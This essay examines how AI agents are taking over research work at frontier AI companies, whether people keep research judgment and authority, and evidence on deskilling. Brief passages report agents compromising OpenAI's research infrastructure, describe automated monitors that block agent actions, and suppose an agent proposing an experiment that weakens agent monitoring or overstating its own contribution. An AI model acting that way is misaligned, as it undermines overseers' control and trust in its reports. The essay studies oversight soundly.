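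The direction of change is clearer than how much of the work agents now do. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they wrote more of it and also did much more technical troubleshooting and experiment monitoring. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. The number of experiments per person running them was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown substantially.

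Troubleshooting looks like execution but includes some judgment. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer decided that the crashes needed fixing and gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude decided what to test, changing one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days it would normally have taken.

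Agents already far outperform human researchers on tasks where people set both the goal and the scoring method in advance. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so this result does not mean that real training became 52 times faster.

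### How much faster the models improve

Some of this extra activity could be wasted. The best outside evidence that it isn't all waste is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

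METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks faster than it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a central estimate of 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

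The gains from AI shrink as the measure gets closer to research results. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Progress on benchmarks roughly doubled. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) similarly reported working 3 times as fast at the median, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures have different baselines, so they can only be compared roughly. But they are consistent with writing code having become much faster while the time spent deciding, understanding and waiting for computers has not fallen much.

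METR's evidence is seriously limited because outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for its conclusion.

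Even with this evidence, researchers still had to judge what it meant. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

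According to Globaia's summary of the review, the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". This is good evidence that Anthropic still needed its researchers in October 2026, but it doesn't show whether the company needed them to choose experiments, rescue failed ones or interpret the results.

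### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's 26% figure comes closer to describing who does what. It uses Epoch AI's scale, on which an AI "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, states that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

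At least 64% of the work was therefore at the collaborative level, where a person still makes the decisions and does far more than approve reports. But the division of work is changing quickly. In six months, a quarter of the work moved from the collaborative level or below to one where a person mainly supervises.

Anthropic based the rating on about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

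Claude was therefore rating its own work. It might exaggerate its part, or it might credit a person with a decision that the person only rubber-stamped, since making a decision and rubber-stamping one would look much the same in a Slack message. The sample also depended on written records, so it would omit a lunch conversation in which two researchers dropped a line of work unless one of them wrote it down. Conception probably leaves fewer written records than execution, so the rating may understate what people contribute to conception.

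### What researchers still decide

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is older but gives the fullest account of which tasks people keep. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it.

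Staff consistently kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that called for taste or knowledge of the organization. One engineer said, "I usually keep the high-level thinking and design", and handed over whatever else was possible. Staff also reported the smallest productivity gains in design and planning. But many said the boundary keeps moving, and the transcripts support this. The share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9% in six months.

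The respondents were not typical employees. About half answered a general invitation, and the rest were among the staff messaged directly, 31% of whom replied. Staff who felt strongly about Claude were probably more likely to take part, and because the survey was not anonymous, respondents may have described its effects too favorably. They were also using much weaker models than Anthropic had a year later.

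By August 2026, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The two companies were probably measuring different things, which would explain the apparent conflict with the rise at Anthropic. Anthropic counted transcripts that included the design of code, which is largely about how to build something. OpenAI measured how much of its agents' text was higher-level planning. A researcher can choose an experiment and leave the agent to plan how to carry it out.

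A small planning share is consistent with very different ways of working. One researcher may spend a morning working out which experiment would settle a question, then give the agent a finished plan. Another may have a vague idea, start ten agents on ten versions of it, and keep whichever scores best. The agents write little about planning in both cases, even though only the first involved much planning.

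The second approach can be sensible when experiments cost little, because trying ten versions can be quicker than working out which one is best. One Anthropic researcher who ran many copies of Claude on the same problem found the work more creative for this reason. But the approach makes interpreting the results more important, because the best of ten scores is often partly luck. If recipe B had the top score among ten equally good recipes, random variation alone could have put it ahead of recipe A.

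People also choose different work when it takes less effort to carry out. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This included exploratory research, but also dashboards, documentation and small repairs. Some of researchers' new choices are therefore about minor projects they would once have ignored.

People still make some of the largest decisions. In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In keeping with its promise to slow down, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

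OpenAI's managers could stop a particular line of work, but doing so left the research organization as a whole almost as busy as before. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for the affected kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

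### Interventions and reviews

Many of Anthropic's staff described their work in 2025 as managing agents. One estimated that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Staff tended to give Claude tasks whose results they could easily verify. Most saved time, but some spent much longer on a task with Claude than without it, partly because they had to understand code they had not written.

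The staff study includes a clear case of evaluative judgment. A security engineer rejected a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing a talented but inexperienced engineer might suggest. Only someone with experience would have recognized the danger. Like the approver of the recipe B report, the engineer was checking an AI's work, but unlike the approver, the engineer could see what was wrong with it.

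People have been intervening less often in Claude's work. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff had been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less and less for a year. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

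Better agents are surely part of the reason. But Anthropic counted a session as successful if a Claude judge found that the agent had clearly done what the user asked and needed no correction. A session with a mistake still counts as a success if neither the user nor the judge notices the mistake. The comparison of recipes A and B might well count as one, since the agent did everything the researcher asked and wrote a clear report.

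OpenAI's figure on interventions has the opposite problem, because a researcher can intervene with very little understanding. Suppose three researchers each interrupt the agent comparing the recipes. The first writes that recipe A uses an old default learning rate and tells the agent to tune it. The second sees an error message and tells the agent to try again. The third asks for a shorter report. All three have intervened, but only the first has shown any sign of judging the experiment.

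A researcher who doesn't intervene may have read everything and found nothing wrong, or may not have looked. A falling rate of intervention could therefore mean that agents are improving, that people are paying less attention, or both.

OpenAI's analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. Unclear outcomes are probably common in the work where judgment matters most, such as when a new training method helps on one test and hurts on another. People might intervene more often in that work because it is difficult, or less often because they can't tell what to correct.

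Machines now do some of the checking. Anthropic uses one automated monitor to examine agents' actions before they happen and block dangerous ones. In August 2026 the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Another system examines completed work, flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for a closer look, and sends the roughly 50 highest-priority ones to people.

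People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the records that the second system flags. These monitors look for dangerous behavior, not mistaken research findings, so the ratio doesn't measure how often researchers read their own agents' reports. But at this volume, even reviewers who examine all 50 cases carefully depend on software to have picked the right ones.

### Who knows how the work is done

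Braverman would have wanted to know who understands the work, but usage data do not show this. *Coercion is All You Need?*, a study presented to the American Sociological Association in August 2026, reports interviews with software engineers at US technology companies. It found that the early effects of AI coding tools were "not the deskilling of the 20th century", because the engineers themselves still held the knowledge of their work.

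Unlike Taylor, who collected the machinists' knowledge before he gave them instructions, the technology executives had bought tools without knowing how best to use them, and left ordinary engineers to find out how to make the investment pay. The executives still issued commands about the tools, and these often conflicted with what the engineers thought the tools were good for.

Among the engineers, "adopters" made the tools part of their expertise, while "jockeys" tried to gain influence by running them for other employees. "Peripheral users" obeyed the command but used AI only for tasks outside their core work. "Artisans" rejected the tools as a threat to their craft, and "ideologues" resisted them because they had chosen the profession to avoid doing social harm.

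Engineers who use AI only for peripheral work are another reason to be cautious about usage figures. An engineer told to use AI might run agents all day on documentation and minor repairs but still design and write the important code by hand. A colleague who has delegated the important code as well could have the same usage in the company's statistics, despite having kept much less of the work.

The study supports the view that engineers still have real knowledge, but it doesn't settle the question for AI research. Its subjects worked at technology companies in general, the abstract doesn't give the number of interviews, and its conclusion covers only the initial stages of adoption. Frontier AI companies may be past that stage. Their managers may also know more about the tools, since many helped build them.

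Anthropic's staff study suggests how researchers could lose the knowledge even if management never takes it away. One employee said they used to explore every setting of a new tool to learn what it could do, but now asked AI instead and could no longer recall the answers when talking with colleagues. Such knowledge would help a researcher notice recipe A's old learning rate. Another employee said that debugging a hard problem used to involve reading a lot of code that was irrelevant to it, which taught people how the system worked.

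The study describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but using Claude may weaken those skills. Staff disagreed about how much this mattered. Some occasionally did a task without Claude to stay in practice. One admitted to losing skills but said those skills were no longer needed and could come back if necessary. Another thought that exploring ideas faster had sped up learning.

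Colleagues were also sharing knowledge less often. One employee estimated that 80 to 90% of questions now went to Claude, and a senior engineer said that junior staff came with questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. OpenAI's quiet support channel may reflect a similar change. When a researcher asks a colleague why an experiment failed, the colleague also learns that it failed, and may remember the failure when a similar result turns up elsewhere.

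Much of the checking therefore still draws on experience gained before AI agents. One senior engineer mostly used AI where he already knew what the answer should look like, and said he had learned to tell by doing software engineering "the hard way". He thought that if he had had AI earlier in his career, he would have had to make a deliberate effort to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

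## Whether choosing research directions will stay a human task

Moving from coding to setting research directions is a lasting promotion only if AI does not later take over that task too. Some writers expect people to keep it because they think machines will not acquire research taste. Others think AI will acquire taste like any other ability, so people would set directions only for a while.

张 (2026) takes the first view in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, arguing that in open-ended science, deciding what to ask and what would count as a meaningful answer is still fundamentally a human task. The article cites the economist Ajay Agrawal, who holds that judgment gains value as prediction gets cheaper and now considers asking questions the most valuable part of research. In one example, a Stanford geneticist gave an AI system called Kosmos a dataset with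 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that separated two kinds of DNA region, but after the geneticist corrected it, it found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed. Another of the article's examples points the other way. Researchers at Imperial College London gave a Google system only published literature and data, and in about two days it reached essentially the same explanation they had reached through years of unpublished experiments.

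How long people keep an edge in choosing research directions depends partly on what research taste is. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer compares two accounts. The mathematician Richard Hamming thought great research took courage and aesthetic vision. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks taste comes mostly from experience and from how much a person learns from each example. Iyer concludes that taste will be hard to train, because a model cannot replay the history of technology as a training exercise.

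Nanda, however, sees the obstacle as a shortage of feedback, which varies between fields. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost, while each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. AI research has both quick feedback from small experiments and slow feedback from full-size training runs. Models may therefore learn to choose good small experiments long before they learn which ideas deserve a large run.

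Anthropic takes the second view. Favaro and Clark write that taste might be "just another AI capability", which models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The comparison is not very strong, because most people can tell at once whether somebody has explained a joke correctly. Favaro and Clark also doubt that progress depends much on taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Even so, Favaro and Clark call taste a human advantage "for now" and accept that more data and computing power might never produce the judgment of a great researcher.

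### A test on 129 wrong turns

Anthropic has tested a small part of this ability, choosing the next step in an investigation. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

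There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of them, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026.

These figures come from moments Anthropic deliberately picked because the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so they do not show that the model chooses better than a researcher most of the time. Almost any sensible alternative looks good when the original choice is known to be a mistake. A colleague with a fresh eye might also have beaten the original choice more than half the time, but Anthropic reported no such comparison.

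Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's moves were detours and the rest were strong, the model would have the better suggestion about 31% of the time, using 64% for the detours and 20% for the strong moves. For that share to exceed half, more than two thirds of the moves would have to be detours. This calculation is rough because many real moves are neither detours nor strong, and the 20% figure covers several models.

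Another problem is that the judge knew the outcome. Suppose a run crashes, and the researcher spends an hour checking the data before finding that a machine was faulty. The judge would prefer a model's suggestion to check the machines, even if the evidence at the time made bad data more likely. The judge also could not see where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody tried it. Hindsight therefore probably favors the model in the first set of moments and the researcher in the second, where the judge knew that the researcher's move had worked.

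The second set was meant as a check on the judge. The judge did not prefer ideas from other Claude models in that set, which rules out one worry, that it simply favors their ideas.

The rise from 51% to 64%, or about 17 more wins, is better evidence than either number alone because both models were tested on the same moments. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because, with only 129 moments, chance could move each figure by about eight points either way.

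A model whose suggestions are usually worse than the researcher's own choices could still be useful to her. If she saw its suggestion before each decision and could recognize the good ones, she would avoid some detours and still follow her own ideas when they were better. But if she could not tell which suggestions were good, following all of them would make her work worse.

### A problem with a score and two without one

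The strongest result for AI comes from the project in which people chose the problem and Claude agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

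(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

According to Anthropic, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% accuracy and the agents' 79.4%.

If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents put in about ten times as many hours. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Research taste includes knowing which findings will hold at a larger scale, so this seriously limits the 97% as evidence about judgment.

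Favaro and Clark write that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played. That role mattered a lot, though, because a fixed score lets an agent try something, see whether the number rises and try again, without deciding what counts as progress.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, count this experiment among the tasks that a program can score automatically. To find out what happens without such a score, they use a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote that paper then review the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

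They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data that differ from its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents went wrong when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up six approaches within fourteen hours and, with about 110 hours left, stuck to arguing that no such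 detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues list five kinds of failure:

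- poor judgment about what makes research publishable
- uncreative responses to flaws in the design
- failure to back out of dead ends
- poor use of time and money
- drift away from instructions

The first three are close to what people usually mean by a lack of taste. They may also explain how the agents could do well on Anthropic's test and badly here. A model may be good at suggesting the next step but still not notice that the last fifty steps have led nowhere.

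The evidence has several weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. The study also covered only two questions. A rerun of one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, although that model found real-world data to work with. Both models are now out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues planned tests with stronger ones.

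Their survey of colleagues shows the risk of relying on assumptions about what agents cannot do. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven respondents expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. The agents fixed every such error except one, a bug in the software that ran them.

If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, a company might be able to teach models research taste by rewarding work the reviewers approved. But both papers in this study were bad, so the reviewers' rejections are not evidence that they would recognize a good one.

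### Choosing the problem itself

In all of these tests, people chose the problem. TastyBench, an early attempt to measure research taste, came closer to testing that choice. It distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning according to how quickly they gained citations over their first fifteen months. Models then saw the core ideas of two papers at a time and had to predict which paper had gained citations faster.

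Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 did about equally badly on this test. The developers concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but could not say whether the models were worse than people, because no people took the test. Citations also reward fashionable topics and well-known authors as well as good ideas. These models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

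Another way to find out who chooses is to look at what scientists ask AI to do. In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of 1,819 academic scientists who had joined its program for researchers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, sorted more than half a million of their messages to ChatGPT by purpose. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the study, gives the breakdown for messages about research ideas:

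| What the scientist asked for | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Refine an idea the scientist already had | About 36% |
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | About 35% |
| Propose a research question | About 23% |
| Unclear | About 6% |

About 68% of the scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine ideas. In most messages about ideas, people supplied the starting point, but Liao and colleagues found that this varied with the stage of research. Scientists exploring broad directions often asked the AI what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually supplied it themselves and asked for improvements or criticism.

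This is surprising if one expects people to hand over the details before the broad choices. It may be because asking for a list of directions takes almost no effort and doesn't commit anyone to pursuing them. Such a request could still have a large effect, because one message asking for ten topics may start a project, and the next fifty messages about that project would count as the scientist's own idea. The share of messages is therefore a poor measure of who shaped the research.

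许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports further limits. The participants were already interested in AI, and a program sorted the messages without anyone reading them. Liao also said that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worried that scientists who get their ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics. The field could then explore less even if each scientist's choice was reasonable.

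AI also gives people more hypotheses to choose from. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. A longer backlog makes good selection more valuable, but also makes it more tempting to let an AI rank the hypotheses.

### Being better at choosing and having the final say

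Even if agents become better than people at choosing research directions, people may still have the final say. A person has authority if the company acts on her choice, even when an AI's choice would lead to better results. A patient, for example, decides whether to have an operation, although the surgeon knows much more about it.

Anthropic's test measured advantage, whereas the Atria Dawn figures on who made the final decisions measured authority. Either could change without the other.

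Even if AI became better than people at choosing research directions, a company could have good reasons to leave the choice to people. An advantage is always relative to a goal. An agent that is better at raising test scores is not necessarily better at deciding whether anyone should build a system with higher scores, and the people who must live with the result have a claim to make that decision. Somebody also has to answer for the choice, which is part of Mohseni's case for keeping accountable people in charge of science.

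An agent that chooses experiments better than people on average may also make a rare, disastrous choice. Suppose it makes the better choice 99 times in 100, and on the hundredth it proposes an experiment that would weaken the company's monitoring of agents. A person with a veto can stop that experiment if she recognizes it as dangerous, even if she is worse than the agent at choosing experiments. The company may also not know which of them chooses better, since this is hard to measure.

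However, using the authority leads to more mistakes once the agents are right more often than the person overruling them. Suppose a research director and her agents disagree about twenty experiments a year, and the agents are right about fifteen of them. If she always insists on her own choice, she will be wrong three times as often as if she always defers. Her company may reasonably ask her to overrule the agents only when she has a specific reason. If she has stopped following the work closely, she will have fewer such reasons each year, until she hardly ever uses the authority she still has.

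Her decisions would also rest increasingly on information from the agents. Zitnik proposes a system for biomedical research in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses against new results and keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. They might choose better with such a record than from memory if it was accurate and complete. But they would depend on the AI for their knowledge of earlier findings, and they would find it hard to notice an omission by reading the record alone.

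In October 2026, OpenAI announced new results in mathematics, computer science and physics, and described the AI-written manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *AI-assisted science*). It asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. This gives people a chance to form their own view of what a result means before deciding what to do next. The approach suits mathematics, where people can take their time to understand a theorem, but an AI company that wants to use a finding in its next model has much less reason to wait.

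People can rely on an AI's information and still make the decision themselves. Suppose the company has accepted recipe B, and an agent now lists five possible experiments, ranked by how much each should improve the model. The director picks the fourth because it would also make the model easier to monitor. She has used the agent's estimates but added a goal that the ranking left out. If she had picked the top experiment because of its rank, the agent would in effect have made the decision.

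## Whether people can judge work they no longer do

A researcher needs a reason to reject an agent's report or to pick the fourth experiment on its list instead of the first. So far, researchers have drawn many of those reasons from experiments they ran themselves. If good judgment about research comes from doing research, automating execution will gradually weaken people's ability to evaluate the results, even at a company that wants them to keep doing so.

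This could happen in three ways. Experienced researchers could lose skills they stop practicing, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators, though they may recover them quickly. Newcomers could fail to acquire those skills in the first place. A team could also lose detailed knowledge of its own systems while every member remains highly skilled in general. For example, even an excellent researcher will miss recipe A's old default if nobody on the team knows it is there.

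### Learning a new tool with an assistant

The clearest experiment on learning is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. Then, without AI, they took a quiz on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

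The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which test the skill closest to supervising a coding agent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Errors probably explain much of the gap. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, and the median participant with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people who fixed them on their own had to learn it.

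Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| What the participant did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
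| Began with questions and ended up delegating | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the assistant repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and were no slower. The two with the highest scores had let the assistant write the code, as the delegators did, but then asked it questions about the code. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able, and those who kept asking the assistant to debug may already have been struggling.

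These participants were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. AI researchers also keep meeting new tools and methods, so the problem would continue after their training. But the session took about an hour, and the programmers had no job that depended on learning Trio. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents would reduce learning further, because people would not have to think about how to phrase each question.

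*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial with a similar result. About a thousand high-school students practiced mathematics, some of them with a basic GPT-4 tutor. Those with the tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took unaided.

### When the expert no longer needs the trainee

Newcomers may also lose the chance to take part. Matthew Beane, who studies how organizations adopt new technology, watched surgeons at five hospitals over two years and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), he found that trainees learned traditional open surgery well by taking on more and more of the operation, but that this approach failed with surgical robots.

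An open operation usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs the trainee's help. A robot lets the surgeon control all the instruments alone from a console. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane estimates that trainees got ten to twenty times less practice with the robot. They often just watched from a second console. When they did operate, the surgeon corrected them in front of everyone and kept taking back control. Many finished their training with a license to use the robot but without crucial skills.

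A minority of trainees became competent by unofficial means, which Beane calls shadow learning. They specialized in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training, and practiced with simulators and videos. They also operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than hospital rules required. Nobody punished them for it. The profession ended up with very narrow specialists and too few experts to meet demand.

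Surgeons had stopped needing the help through which trainees learned, though no hospital had decided to stop training them. Something similar may be happening to physics students. Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, describes how the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz asked Claude to reproduce published calculations, a job he might once have given a graduate student. Claude reproduced the results of one of his papers in about twenty minutes, although his own code had taken weeks to write. It also pointed out a better algorithm that he hadn't known about. Schwartz, who is also a visiting researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he still doesn't know how to train graduate students.

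Junior AI researchers can learn from mistakes more easily than trainee surgeons can, because they can fail at a small training run and try again without hurting a patient, provided the company allows the time and computing power. But senior AI researchers are handing over the hands-on work too, whereas the senior surgeons in Beane's study were still operating.

Some newcomers may never get a trainee position. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, analyzed nearly all US online job advertisements. After the release of ChatGPT, openings for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15% relative to openings for senior ones. They found no such decline in mechanical engineering. Employers also began asking for more experience under the same job titles, and in the remaining junior advertisements they put more emphasis on problem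 solving, communication and attention to detail.

One company can avoid the cost of training juniors by hiring people who learned elsewhere, but this stops working if every company does it. Job advertisements are only indirect evidence of training, since a company could hire fewer juniors and teach them better. Zinner also reports mixed signs from a study of 41 million scientific papers. Papers associated with AI had about two junior scientists instead of nearly three, but juniors who adopted AI came to lead projects about 1.4 years sooner. They may have learned faster, or started leading before they had learned as much. Most of the papers predate generative AI.

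### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centers introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

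Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterward, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, so beginners' mistakes cannot explain the drop.

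Other changes might explain the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Margondai and colleagues add that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a true loss of skill.

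Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with AI, down from 28.4% earlier, when they worked without it. Relying too heavily on the AI could explain this, but so could a busier schedule or healthier patients. In a later reply to critics, Budzyń and two coauthors described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterward. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without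 it. After adjustment, that final rate was about the same as their starting rate, so it isn't clear that they learned anything from the AI.

The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once people work without AI again. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, notes that it covered one center and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

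The colonoscopy evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that experts quickly and permanently lose their skill. But all these doctors were still doing colonoscopies, handling the camera and watching the screen throughout, while the AI only pointed things out. A researcher who hands an entire experiment to an agent stops practicing altogether.

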